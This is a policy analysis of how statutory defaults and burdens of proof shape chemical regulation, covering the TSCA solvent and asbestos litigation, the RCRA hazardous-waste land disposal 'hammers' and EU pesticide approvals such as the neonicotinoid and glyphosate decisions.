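The Act sets a higher standard of proof than agencies usually face. The test is whether a reasonable mind could accept the evidence on record as adequate, wording that the Fifth Circuit quoted from an earlier case in *Central and South v. EPA* (2000). Bergeson's *The East Fork Decision* (2026) concludes that EPA can't set aside information in its files without a robust justification. Companies that make or use a chemical supply much of that information.

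*East Fork* brings back part of what Congress removed in 2016. Congress deleted the words "least burdensome", but the Act still requires EPA to regulate only "to the extent necessary", a phrase that was also in the 1976 version. The court relied on that phrase to object to bans that go further than the risk in each use requires. EPA must show, use by use, that the risk is unreasonable and calls for a remedy as severe as a ban, though it doesn't have to estimate the cost of every milder measure, as it did before 2016. This will make broad bans slower to write and easier to challenge.

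EPA can still ban methylene chloride in the most dangerous uses if it does this work. It is less clear whether it has to, because the court cancelled the finding of risk along with the rule. If the 2020 findings for 47 uses apply again, EPA has a duty to remove those risks; otherwise, it has no such duty until it makes new findings. The 2019 ban on selling methylene chloride paint strippers to consumers was not at issue in the case.

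### An asbestos ban that no court has tested

Two months later, on 19 November 2026, another panel of the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges to the ban on chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still import. The chemical industry had argued that EPA had gone too far. A steelworkers' union had wanted better protection for workers until the ban took full effect, and health groups had wanted EPA to ban other kinds of asbestos and more uses. The court held that none of the challengers had shown standing, meaning a concrete injury that gives someone the right to sue.

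The industry's case resembled the argument that won in 1991. The American Chemistry Council (2026), a trade association, complained in a court filing that EPA "did not consider any real alternative regulatory action other than a ban". But the industry associations wrote only about one sentence on standing in their opening brief, and assumed it was obvious that a ban would harm companies that use asbestos. Engelhardt (2026), writing the court's opinion in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, replied that the associations never showed who their members were or how the ban would injure them.

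Olin, a company the ban directly affected, had been a party to the case but withdrew in May 2026. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) reports that the steelworkers' union described thousands of exposed workers but did not name one. The health groups did submit evidence on time, but the court thought the injuries they feared were too speculative.

If Olin had stayed in the case, the court might well have ruled on the ban itself. Engelhardt notes that *East Fork* had vacated "a similar EPA rule" and declines to discuss what that means for later cases. The ban has therefore survived without any court finding that EPA justified it. It is still fairly secure, because the Act allows only 60 days to challenge a new rule in this way, and that period ended in 2024.

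Companies have also begun to adapt. Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the industry dropped one of its claims in May 2026 because its members were already complying with the requirement at issue. A chlorine plant that has paid to replace its asbestos equipment gains little from a later ruling that it didn't have to.

### The solvent rules under revision

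EPA issued the trichloroethylene rule on 17 December 2024, five weeks before President Trump returned to office. A court suspended it in January 2025, and Trump's freeze on recent regulations delayed it further, according to EPA's *Update on the Status of TSCA Risk Management Rule for TCE* (2025). Most of the bans, including those on all consumer products, still took effect by 15 September 2025, according to a later EPA update of the same title (2025).

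EPA's exemptions allowed some critical uses to continue on condition that employers protect their workers. After companies challenged these conditions, EPA postponed them several times, and in May 2026 it postponed them until the litigation ends, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government. For now, companies can use the exemptions without meeting the conditions.

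EPA plans to revise the rule. Unions that had sued because they found it too weak dropped their case in March 2026, but *Labor unions U-turn on chemical solvent case* (Borst, 2026) reports that they remain involved to oppose the industry's challenge.

At EPA's request, the Fifth Circuit paused the lawsuit over the ban on perchloroethylene, which is best known as a dry-cleaning fluid (Bloomberg Law, *Court Stays Perchloroethylene Case So EPA Can Revise Rule*, 2025). In March 2026 EPA expected to propose a new version of the rule that summer and complete it in 2027 (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Plans to Issue Revised Perchloroethylene Rule by Summer*, 2026). By July the proposal had slipped to "later in 2026". That month EPA (2026) also gave companies more time to meet some requirements for perchloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride. The case over carbon tetrachloride is on hold indefinitely, according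 to Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that specialises in chemicals.

Congress may also amend the Act. The agenda for a trade association's December 2026 meeting includes the prospects for legislation and *East Fork* (Bergeson & Campbell's *Recent Federal Developments for November 2026* (2026)).

### Whether the 2016 trigger caused the bans

The obvious rival explanation is that EPA bans chemicals when Democrats run it, and that the trigger mattered little. Joe Biden's EPA issued all five rules of 2024, and Donald Trump's EPA has delayed or reopened most of them.

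The years before 2016 are strong evidence against that view. Democrats held the presidency for 16 of the 25 years after the 1991 ruling, and EPA completed no restrictions under this part of the Act in any of those 16 years. President Obama's EPA proposed bans on some uses of methylene chloride and trichloroethylene only after Congress had changed the law.

The first Trump administration, which set out to reduce regulation, restricted more existing chemicals under the new law than the Clinton and Obama administrations together had under the old one. In 2019 it banned methylene chloride paint strippers for consumers, a rule that an industry group challenged in *Labor Council v. EPA*. Two weeks before leaving office in January 2021, it restricted five chemicals that persist in the environment, because Congress had set a deadline. It also made the first findings of unreasonable risk for all ten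 chemicals that Congress had told EPA to evaluate, including those EPA later banned.

The pattern has continued in Trump's second term. In August 2026 EPA published a draft evaluation that found unreasonable risks to workers from ethylene dibromide (Bergeson's *EPA Draft TSCA Risk Evaluation of Ethylene Dibromide Identifies Significant Contributions* (2026)). Drafts for two more chemicals followed in October (Bergeson's *EPA Releases Draft Risk Evaluations for trans-1,2-Dichloroethylene and 1,2-Dichloropropane* (2026)). The administration would probably not be building a case against these chemicals if it could easily ignore them.

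The president does affect how severe the rules are. Trump's EPA left commercial users out of its 2019 ban on paint strippers, though most of the people who had died were workers. Biden's EPA adopted the single finding for a whole chemical and the assumption about protective equipment, both of which supported broader bans. In May 2025 Trump's EPA told the Fifth Circuit that it would no longer defend two of its earlier positions on methylene chloride (Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025)). This probably weakened the rule's defense, although the judges might have vacated the rule anyway. EPA also cited the president's deregulation orders when it explained why it was reconsidering the perchloroethylene rule.

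So the trigger seems to have ensured that EPA would act on these chemicals, while the administration strongly influenced whether it banned them. The timing of the 2024 rules fits both influences. EPA issued them about four years after its findings, close to the Act's latest possible deadline, including extensions, and shortly before a change of president.

The other rival explanation is that EPA banned chemicals that industry was already abandoning. This is largely true of asbestos. American consumption fell from about 803,000 tonnes in 1973 to about 55,000 in 1989, before the first ban, and to a few hundred tonnes a year by the early 2020s. Lawsuits by sick workers, limits on workplace exposure and public fear caused most of the decline. By 2024 only the chlorine industry still imported raw asbestos, for use in eight plants, so the ban had few opponents and cost little.

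But declining use can't fully explain even the asbestos ban. Consumption had been below 2,000 tonnes a year since about 2007, and for most of the time since then EPA didn't try to ban the remaining uses. The small market made a ban easy, but EPA issued one only once it had a duty to evaluate asbestos.

The explanation is weaker for the solvents. When EPA evaluated methylene chloride, trichloroethylene and perchloroethylene, American companies were still making or importing more than 100 million pounds of each per year. The availability of substitutes mattered more in determining which uses EPA banned. It banned consumer products, for which other solvents existed, and mostly exempted hard-to-replace uses or delayed banning them. In one case, several large American retailers also acted before EPA. They agreed in 2018 to stop selling methylene chloride paint strippers, and EPA's ban followed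 in 2019.

Congress changed several things at once in 2016, so it is hard to tell which change produced the increase. It added deadlines, excluded costs from the finding of risk and removed the "least burdensome" requirement. The old Act's trigger achieved very little without these changes. The five chemicals that EPA restricted in January 2021 suggest that the deadlines were important, because EPA had to issue those rules by a set date and did not need to find risk first. Even those rules had many exceptions. EPA revised the rule on the flame retardant decaBDE in 2024, and in May 2026 an appeals court told it to reconsider the 2024 version, which did not adequately cover waste and sewage (Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend*).

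Deadlines have worked much less well for the next group of chemicals. In December 2019 EPA named 20 high-priority chemicals, including ethylene dibromide and the two in the October drafts, and it should have finished evaluating them by mid-2023. More than three years later, it was still publishing drafts for these three. Under TSCA, a late evaluation does not take a chemical off the market, whereas a missed deadline under the federal hazardous waste law could trigger a ban. Opponents of a chemical can only ask a court to set EPA a new deadline.

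## Hazardous waste bans that took effect unless the agency acted

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 (RCRA) is the main federal law on hazardous waste, such as the used solvents, acids and metal sludges that factories and other businesses throw away. At first it set ordinary deadlines, which had little effect. EPA had until April 1978 to write the main rules but issued them between 1980 and 1983, some under court order. Meanwhile, toxic waste was leaking into groundwater from sites still in operation.

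In November 1984 Congress amended RCRA and set EPA 76 new deadlines. According to GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1988), eight of these had a "hammer", a requirement written into the law that takes effect if the agency misses the date. Six of the eight hammers concerned land disposal, which means putting waste in a landfill, a pond or a deep well. The law set a series of dates on which land disposal of successive groups of wastes would become illegal or restricted unless EPA had set standards for treating them before disposal.

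### Hard and soft hammers

A hard hammer was a full ban on land disposal. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, a company may still dispose of waste on land if it has treated the waste to EPA's standard, or if it shows "to a reasonable degree of certainty" that nothing hazardous will leave the site for as long as the waste remains hazardous. If EPA had set no standard, only the second exception was available, and it is very hard to meet, especially for metals, which never break down.

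A soft hammer was a conditional ban under which the waste could still go into a landfill or pond, but only if the site met the standards for new ones. This normally meant two liners, a leak collection system and groundwater monitoring. The company that produced the waste also had to certify that it had looked for treatment and found no practical alternative to dumping. The soft hammer did not restrict disposal in deep wells.

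Congress applied the hard hammer first to solvents and dioxins, and then to the "California list", a group of mostly liquid wastes containing cyanides, toxic metals, strong acids, PCBs or other halogenated (mainly chlorinated) chemicals. EPA had to rank all other listed wastes by volume and danger and divide them into thirds, with the worst in the first. The first two thirds faced only a soft hammer until 8 May 1990, when a hard hammer would apply to every scheduled waste that still had no standard.

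The most dangerous of the ranked wastes were therefore under the milder threat the longest. Congress may have feared that suddenly banning such large volumes of waste would leave companies with nowhere to send it. Congress also let EPA postpone any of these bans for up to two years if the country lacked treatment capacity. A company that had signed a contract for new capacity could get up to two more years.

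### What EPA did at each deadline

EPA issued rules for every group by its deadline, usually with little time to spare. EPA's *Hazardous Waste Management System; Land Disposal Restrictions* (1986), which set the standards for solvents and dioxins, appeared one day before the ban was due to take effect.

| Deadline | Wastes | Default if EPA set no standard | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 November 1986 | Solvents and dioxins | Full ban | EPA set standards and postponed the ban for some categories |
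| 8 July 1987 | California list | Full ban | EPA set standards for some wastes, and the automatic ban took effect for others |
| 8 August 1988 | Solvents, dioxins and California list, in deep wells | Full ban | EPA issued rules setting dates for the restrictions |
| 8 August 1988 | First third | Conditional ban | EPA set standards for some wastes, and the soft hammer applied to the rest |
| 8 June 1989 | Second third | Conditional ban | EPA set standards for some wastes, and the soft hammer applied to the rest |
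| 8 May 1990 | Final third and any scheduled wastes left over | Full ban | EPA issued the last standards that day |

In July 1987, Congress's ban on California-list wastes automatically took effect for liquids containing cyanides or metals and for dilute halogenated wastewater, because EPA had set no standards for them. That ban was still in force more than a year later, according to EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for First Third Scheduled Wastes* (1988). EPA had set standards for wastes on the list that contained PCBs and for some that contained other halogenated chemicals. For strong acids, it copied Congress's ban into its own rules.

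But this ban applied only above certain concentrations, such as 1,000 milligrams of cyanide or 500 milligrams of lead per litre of liquid. A company that got its waste below the limit could still dump it, so in practice the automatic ban worked much like a treatment standard set by Congress.

The soft hammer also applied automatically. EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for Second Third Scheduled Wastes* (1989) set standards for part of the second third and some wastes left over from the first, and the soft hammer applied to the others. EPA (1990) set the remaining standards in the last rule, published in full on 1 June.

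### Deadlines with and without hammers

By April 1988, deadlines had passed for four requirements with hammers and 62 without. GAO found that EPA had completed three of the four (75%) but only 24 of the 62 (39%).

Four deadlines are too few to prove much. Even if hammers had no effect, EPA would do at least this well by luck about 18% of the time. Congress also probably attached hammers to the tasks it cared about most, and EPA might have put those first anyway.

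In other ways GAO's count understates the difference. The one hammer deadline EPA missed was for deciding companies' petitions to take their waste off the hazardous list. EPA decided 147 of the 150 petitions in time, and the other three companies lost their temporary exemptions. GAO also counted a task as completed even if EPA finished it late. EPA issued rules on exporting hazardous waste in August 1986, nine months after the deadline, and guidelines on government purchases of recycled paper more than two years late. It met the other three hammer deadlines, but never by more than a week.

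A better test compares how EPA set treatment standards under different defaults. Where a hard hammer applied, it set standards by the deadline or let Congress's limits take effect. Under the soft hammer, it left some wastes without standards until 1990. EPA had six months to set standards for wastes it added to the hazardous list after November 1984, with no automatic ban if it failed. It missed that deadline, and the Environmental Defense Fund sued. EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program* explains that EPA then agreed to a schedule in court. The agency issued four more sets of rules between 1991 and 1998, partly to meet that schedule and partly because of another lawsuit.

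Since Congress set all these deadlines in one law, differences in public mood between laws can't explain the pattern. But EPA had between two and five and a half years for the wastes with hammers and only six months for the newer wastes, which is very little time to develop a treatment standard. The hammers may also have caused some of the delay on the newer wastes by taking up staff who would have worked on them. They clearly changed which wastes EPA worked on first, but it is less clear that they increased its total output.

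EPA's conduct also suggests that it did not want the full bans. If it had favoured a ban on dumping solvents, it could have got one by doing nothing until November 1986. Earlier that year Porter (1986), the EPA official in charge of solid waste, described the hammers as typically "more draconian" than the agency's normal requirements.

### From a ban to a treatment requirement

After May 1990, a company could still bury most kinds of hazardous waste if it treated the waste first. EPA based the treatment standards on the best technology already available, such as incineration for many wastes containing solvents. Companies can normally meet a standard set this way, so it rarely amounts to a ban. However, EPA's 1988 rule included "no land disposal" as a possible treatment standard, which banned land disposal of any waste given that standard.

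Congress banned a few practices directly in 1984. It prohibited putting liquid hazardous waste in landfills unless the liquid was in containers, and spreading waste oil mixed with dioxin on roads to control dust. Neither ban depended on a study by EPA, and both remain in the U.S. Code.

The treatment requirement was still a large change. When the last rule came out, EPA (1990) expected that by May 1992 companies would have to treat seven million tons of waste that they had been putting in landfills, ponds and other surface sites, and 34 million tons that they had been injecting into deep wells. It estimated that the last rule alone would cost companies $350 million to $440 million a year. Treatment makes waste less toxic or less likely to leak, so groundwater was probably safer even though the waste still went into the ground.

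These tonnages are forecasts, and it is hard to establish how much land disposal actually fell. EPA abandoned its report on hazardous waste produced in 1983 because the data were incomplete and unreliable, so there is no good figure for the period just before the amendments.

Many land disposal sites closed, but many of their owners closed them because they could not meet, or wanted to avoid, stricter standards for the sites themselves. Congress imposed those standards in the same amendments as the bans on particular wastes, and sites would have closed because of them even without the bans. GAO's *Closure Status of RCRA Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Facilities* (1987) reports that the estimated number of sites that had to close rose from 995 to 1,161, partly because some owners gave up plans to continue and partly because EPA discovered more sites. By January 1988 only 323 sites were operating.

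### Rushed rules and neglected work

*Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester, 2024) accepts that hammers avoid the cost and delay of suing a late agency, but warns that they increase the risk of poor rules. An agency rushing to meet the deadline may write a bad rule. If it misses the deadline, perhaps through no fault of its own, a default takes effect that was written by legislators, who know less about the subject than the agency does.

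There is some evidence that the hazardous waste programme produced poor rules. Chemical Waste Management, a disposal company, challenged the part of the May 1990 rule that covered wastes considered hazardous because of a property such as being corrosive or flammable. The court ruled that EPA's standards were too weak because they let companies remove this property without treating any other hazardous substances in the waste. EPA may have written the standards in haste, although it had had five and a half years, and courts have also rejected rules that it wrote without the threat of an automatic ban. Congress later exempted some of these wastes from the ban, including any that had lost the hazardous property by the time they entered certain deep wells.

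The harm to EPA's other work is better documented. About 2,500 of the 5,000 sites that handled hazardous waste may have needed cleaning up, but Congress had set no deadline for cleanups. GAO found that EPA had put the statutory deadlines first and had not set goals for cleanups, which it thought could take until at least 2025. The head of EPA's solid waste office also stopped work on several wastes that had deadlines but no hammers, because she thought the work would use too many resources for little benefit. Her successor agreed that tasks without deadlines got less attention, but said some were also slow because they were complex or involved a lot of public consultation.

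Hammers can be defended on the ground that Congress wanted to change EPA's priorities and succeeded. That defense works if Congress chose the right priorities, but leaking sites were arguably as urgent as new waste. GAO preferred that EPA and Congress agree on measurable goals. This would have given EPA more flexibility, but it would have relied on an agency that had already missed most of its ordinary deadlines.

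The bans also had a side effect on cleanups. Waste buried before a ban took effect could stay in place, but the treatment standards could apply once a company dug it up. GAO later reported that the land disposal restrictions could hinder cleanups they were poorly suited to.

### Industry's influence on the standards

When the default is a ban, companies need the agency to issue a rule, and they will press for the weakest one they can get. An agency that fears the ban as much as the companies do may give in. Congress limited this risk by requiring treatment that would "substantially diminish" the waste's toxicity or the likelihood of its spreading. Without such a minimum, an agency could avoid the ban by issuing a rule that changes almost nothing.

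There is also evidence that hammers strengthen agencies against industry. *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking* (Magill 1995) examines a 1990 law under which the Food and Drug Administration's proposed food labeling rules would become final if it missed its deadline. It finds that the hammer pushed the agency to settle the main issues and considerably strengthened its position against both food companies and the rest of the executive branch. But the agency already wanted to reform food labels. A reluctant agency could propose weak rules and let those become final, so the same hammer might achieve much less.

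Lipton (2026) argues in *Statutory Hammers* that hammers also discourage lawsuits. Manufacturers had little to lose by suing over the 1989 asbestos ban, because they could keep selling their products once the court vacated most of it. If the default is a strict rule, a company that wins its case may end up worse off.

As evidence, Lipton compares two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform. Strict rules on mortgages would have taken effect if a new consumer agency had not issued its own within 18 months of opening. The agency issued them, nobody sued, and lenders later defended the rules before the Supreme Court. Congress also told the Federal Reserve to limit the fees that shops pay on debit card purchases, but provided no default. The Federal Reserve proposed 12 cents per purchase and settled on 21 cents plus a small percentage. Lipton suggests it may have raised the limit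 because it feared banks would sue. A court vacated that limit in 2025, and the case went to appeal.

The comparison is weak evidence. Lipton chose two examples to support a recommendation, and mortgage lenders had unusually little public sympathy after the financial crisis. The debit card lawsuits came from merchants, and the first to sue wanted a lower limit, whereas the theory predicts that banks would sue to remove it.

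Lipton concedes that hammers are blunt and that Congress finds it harder to agree on a strict default than to leave the details to an agency. Congress has used hammers only occasionally, though Lipton recommends them for future laws on subjects including privacy and artificial intelligence. The threat must also be believable. Sylvester points out that the default has to be unwelcome enough to make the agency act, but not so unwelcome that Congress would block it, as it did when it exempted the Tellico Dam.

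## Pesticide approvals under the European Union's precautionary principle

In the European Union, a pesticide's approval expires on a fixed date, and to keep selling it, the manufacturer must prove again that it is safe. The default therefore favours a ban, as it did under the American hazardous waste law. EU pesticide law is also expressly based on the precautionary principle, so it can help show whether the principle adds anything to a strict default and a burden of proof on the manufacturer.

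### How the principle became law

The EU's governments wrote the precautionary principle into the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union now requires environmental policy to be based on the principle, but the treaty does not define it. In a communication in 2000, the European Commission extended the principle to human, animal and plant health. It said precautionary measures should last only as long as the evidence remained incomplete and the risk too high, and it allowed authorities to require producers to supply the missing research.

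The leading judgment concerns animal feed. In December 1998 the Council, in which national governments vote, banned four antibiotics that farmers added to feed to make livestock grow faster, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Council feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. Pfizer, the world's only producer of one of the four, virginiamycin, sued. Pfizer could cite the EU's own scientific committee, which had seen no immediate risk to public health.

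On 11 September 2002, the court upheld the Council's ban on virginiamycin, according to the press release in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). Under its ruling, scientists first assess the risk, and a politically accountable authority then decides how much risk is acceptable and what to do about it. The assessment doesn't have to prove that the danger is real, but it can't rest on conjecture. The authority may depart from its scientists' advice if it gives reasons backed by evidence of similar quality. The judgment therefore allowed the Council to impose the ban despite the uncertainty, but did not require it to.

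Five years later the same court applied the principle when it cancelled the Commission's approval of paraquat, a very poisonous weedkiller, in a case brought by Sweden. The court ruled this way partly because the Commission had not properly examined research linking paraquat to Parkinson's disease. It held that solid evidence raising reasonable doubts about a substance's safety is in principle enough to justify a refusal. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* treats the principle as a limit on the EU institutions' discretion. But pesticide law already required proof of safety in 2007, so the principle may have added little to the result.

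### How the EU approves a pesticide

The EU approves active substances, the ingredients that kill the pest or weed, and each country then authorises the products that contain them. Under *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009*, the manufacturer submits its studies to one member state, which normally has 12 months to draft an assessment. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) then publishes its own conclusion. Finally, the Commission proposes to approve or refuse the substance, and a committee of national officials votes on the proposal.

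A first approval lasts up to ten years and a renewal up to 15. To renew, the manufacturer must apply at least three years before the approval expires and show that the substance still meets the criteria. The substance must have no harmful effect on human health and no "unacceptable" effect on the environment. The word "unacceptable" leaves room for political judgement. The manufacturer needs to show this for only one representative use of one product, so the EU can approve an active substance even if assessors think many of its other uses are unsafe.

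The regulation gives officials less choice about certain hazards. They may not approve a substance that the EU classifies, or should classify, as known or presumed to cause genetic mutations. They also may not approve substances that cause cancer, harm reproduction or disrupt hormones, unless people's exposure would be negligible. The regulation also excludes chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things. These findings trigger a refusal, although officials can still approve some of the barred substances for up to five years if farmers have no other way to control a serious danger to plants.

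Before this regulation, governments could approve even a carcinogen if enough of them voted for it, according to *Cut-off criteria*, a page by PAN Europe, a network of groups that campaign against pesticides. The new prohibitions have had some effect. In 2020 the Commission refused to renew the approval of thiacloprid, an insecticide that the EU had classified as toxic to reproduction, though it also cited the risk to groundwater.

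### What happened to 1,000 older pesticides

In 1993 the EU began to review every active substance already on sale in at least one member state. It hoped to finish by 2003 but took until March 2009. EUbusiness' *EU pesticide review programme* (2009) gives the Commission's final count.

| Outcome | Approximate number | Share of all substances |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the safety assessment | 250 | 26% |
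| Failed the safety assessment | 70 | 7% |
| Manufacturer submitted no dossier, left it incomplete or withdrew it | 670 | 67% |

The health commissioner at the time, Androulla Vassiliou, credited the review with removing more than two-thirds of the substances, according to IATP, an American institute that studies farm policy. This is true, but only about one in ten of those were removed because officials had examined the evidence and found no safe use, and the rest were removed because nobody completed the case for approving them.

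Seventy of the 320 substances that completed the assessment failed it. That is a rough measure of what deliberation achieved, and the refusal rate of about 22% is far higher than the 5% that Orenstein found for Canadian projects. The burden of proof removed up to 670 more substances without any official having to decide that they were dangerous. Under the American chemicals law of 1976, a substance that nobody defended would have stayed on sale.

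Deliberation also partly explains some of those 670 disappearances. A manufacturer that expected to fail had little reason to pay for the studies, and some withdrew their dossiers after the assessment began to go badly. But many of the substances were old and earned very little. Safety studies can cost millions of euros, so a company might give up a harmless pesticide with few sales and defend a dangerous one with many. The burden of proof was very effective at removing pesticides, but which ones it removed depended on profit as well as risk.

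Some substances stayed in use for a time because, as PAN Europe notes, governments could get temporary exemptions for "essential uses" on certain crops. Companies could also reapply, and new substances kept arriving. The European Commission's *Pesticides factsheet* later reported about 500 approved substances. About a quarter were micro-organisms, insect pheromones and plant extracts that the Commission considered low-risk.

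### The neonicotinoid bans

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that a plant absorbs into its tissues, including its pollen and nectar. In 2008, dust from treated maize seed poisoned thousands of honeybee colonies in south-west Germany. New research in 2012 suggested that even small doses could harm bees, and the European Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to reconsider the neonicotinoids clothianidin, imidacloprid and thiamethoxam.

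The regulation lets the Commission review an approval at any time, and the Commission must withdraw or amend the approval if it concludes that the substance no longer meets the criteria. In January 2013 EFSA reported high risks to honeybees from several uses of the three substances and many gaps in the data. The Commission proposed to ban the substances on crops that attract bees. National governments twice failed to reach the majority needed to accept or reject the proposal, so the Commission adopted it alone. The restrictions took effect that December.

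EFSA concluded in February 2018 that most outdoor uses put honeybees or wild bees at risk. Two months later, governments voted to ban all outdoor use but still allow use in permanent greenhouses. The manufacturers later dropped their renewal applications, and all three approvals had expired by the end of 2020.

Bayer and Syngenta sued over the 2013 restrictions. In May 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had to show that the approval criteria were no longer met, because it was reopening an existing approval, but that it could do so by showing that new knowledge undermined the earlier finding of safety. In *Bayer v Commission* (2021), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected Bayer's appeal and confirmed that the Commission need not wait for conclusive proof.

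On the same day in 2018, the General Court cancelled most of the restrictions on fipronil, another insecticide harmful to bees, because the Commission had not weighed the costs and benefits, which its own 2000 communication said it should do. As with the American asbestos ban, a manufacturer won because the authority had not considered enough before restricting its product. The ruling had little practical effect because fipronil's approval had expired in 2017.

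Farmers also kept using neonicotinoids despite the bans, under emergency authorisations. A government may authorise a pesticide for up to 120 days if nothing else can reasonably contain a danger to crops. Many governments did this for neonicotinoids, especially on sugar beet, which aphids infect with a virus. EFSA examined 17 such authorisations from 2020 and 2021 and judged all of them justified. In January 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that governments could not use emergency authorisations for seeds treated with substances that the EU had expressly banned for that purpose.

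A related dispute continues in France, where parliament had banned all neonicotinoids from 2018, including acetamiprid, which the EU still allows. Euronews' *Emergency farming law* (2026) reports that a bill to readmit acetamiprid and flupyradifurone, an insecticide that works in a similar way, divided the parties in July 2026. The bill became law after the Constitutional Council cleared it. LCP's *Acétamipride* reports that the left-wing party La France insoumise planned to present a repeal bill on 29 October. Parliament had banned acetamiprid without waiting for regulators to find it unsafe, and could readmit it just as freely.

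### The glyphosate renewals

Glyphosate is the most widely used weedkiller in the world. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. Later that year the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. The European Chemicals Agency, which advises on the EU's hazard classifications, found in 2017 and again in 2022 that the evidence did not justify classifying it as a carcinogen.

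The cancer agency's finding does not bind the EU. The regulation's bar on carcinogens depends on the EU's own classification, so it never applied to glyphosate. Critics object that the European agencies relied heavily on unpublished studies paid for by manufacturers. This reliance results partly from the burden of proof, since the company that has to prove a substance safe also produces most of the evidence.

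In 2016 the European Commission considered renewing the approval of glyphosate for 15 years. Governments could not agree, and more than a million people signed a petition for a ban. The Commission reduced its proposal to ten years and then to five, and governments narrowly accepted five in November 2017 after Germany changed its position. The opposition did not prevent the renewal, but it brought the next review forward by a decade.

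EFSA completed that review in July 2023. It identified no "critical areas of concern", although it found a high long-term risk to mammals in 12 of the 23 uses it examined and lacked the data to settle some questions. Those 12 uses did not prevent renewal, because one safe use is enough. Governments again failed to agree, and the Commission renewed the approval for ten years, until December 2033. Its conditions include a ban on spraying crops just before harvest to dry them out.

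### Why the two outcomes differed

The committee decides by qualified majority, which since 2014 has meant at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If governments reach no such majority for or against a proposal, even on appeal, the Commission decides.

| Decision | EFSA's main conclusion | Governments' final vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neonicotinoids, 2013 | High risk to bees from several uses, with gaps in the data | No qualified majority | Commission restricted use |
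| Glyphosate, 2017 | Unlikely to cause cancer | Majority for renewal | Renewed for five years |
| Neonicotinoids, 2018 | Most outdoor uses put bees at risk | Majority for a ban | Outdoor use banned |
| Glyphosate, 2023 | No critical concern, with gaps in the data | No qualified majority | Commission renewed for ten years |

Member states deadlocked in both 2013 and 2023, which left the decision to the Commission, and each time it followed EFSA. It restricted one pesticide in 2013 and renewed the other's approval in 2023. The voting rules alone can't explain the different outcomes, and public pressure doesn't explain them well either, since both pesticides faced large campaigns.

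Differences in the evidence best explain why the Commission restricted neonicotinoids in 2013 but renewed glyphosate's approval in 2023. EFSA found that ordinary use of neonicotinoids put bees at risk, and the regulation has a specific criterion for honeybees. EFSA never made an equivalent finding about glyphosate and cancer. But it reported gaps in the data for both, and the precautionary principle allowed the Commission to respond to those gaps differently. The Commission restricted neonicotinoids while important questions were still open, and left open questions about glyphosate for national authorities to consider.

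Substitutes probably mattered too, although their availability is not an ordinary criterion for approval. Most farmers who lost neonicotinoids could switch to other insecticides, and sugar beet growers, who had fewer good options, got exemptions. Glyphosate is harder to replace cheaply, because farmers would have to plough more or use several other weedkillers. President Macron promised in 2017 to end its use in France within three years, but did not do so. Two pesticides are too few to establish how much substitutes contributed, especially as differences in the evidence about their risks could also explain the outcomes.

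### Expiry dates and extensions

If a review runs late for reasons beyond the manufacturer's control, the regulation requires the EU to postpone the expiry date. This greatly weakens the default that approvals expire. By the end of 2022, the Commission had extended the approval of glyphosate four times, the fungicide boscalid five times, and the fungicide dimoxystrobin six times. After its review, the EU refused to renew dimoxystrobin's approval, but by then farmers had used it for years past the original expiry date.

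Environmental groups challenged these extensions and won in November 2025. The General Court ruled that the Commission may not grant extensions automatically, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Plant protection products* (2025). The Commission must check whether the manufacturer contributed to the delay, for example by submitting poor data. It must also set the length of each extension case by case, rather than repeatedly granting short ones as it had been doing.

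The ruling has changed little so far. The Commission continued to propose extensions, according to PAN Europe's *EU Court rulings should lead to better regulation of pesticides*. The Aurelia Stiftung, a German foundation that campaigns for bees, won the part of the case about glyphosate. It complains in APA-OTS's *Glyphosat* (2026) that the Commission refused to re-examine the 2022 extension on the grounds that the ten-year renewal had made the question irrelevant. The foundation sued again on 16 September 2026.

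A separate case challenges the 2023 renewal. According to Agir pour l'Environnement, one of the groups that brought the case, the General Court heard it in April 2026 but had not ruled by 30 October (*Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?*, 2026). Glyphosate remains on sale. Bayer, its best-known manufacturer, won a glyphosate case at the US Supreme Court in June 2026, but the dispute was about which authorities had jurisdiction, not about cancer (Maurin, *US-Supreme-Court urteilt für Bayer in Glyphosat-Streit*, 2026).

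The Commission has proposed removing the expiry dates from many pesticide approvals to reduce paperwork. In September 2026 member states opposed this, though they wanted to relax some other rules, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *EU-Staaten gegen unbefristete Zulassung von Pestiziden* (2026). A pesticide with an unlimited approval would stay on sale until the authorities decided to reopen its case, as they did for neonicotinoids. Its manufacturer would no longer have to defend it at regular intervals.

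### Whether adopting the principle makes regulation stricter

Wiener and Rogers's finding that Europe was not consistently more cautious than the United States was based on a few selected risks. *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), which Wiener edited with three colleagues, includes a broader test. Its contributors listed almost 3,000 risks to health, safety and the environment, drew 100 at random and compared how strictly Europe and the United States regulated each one in every year from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant average difference over the whole period. Europe became somewhat stricter relative to the United States after about 1990, but relative strictness did not change for most risks.

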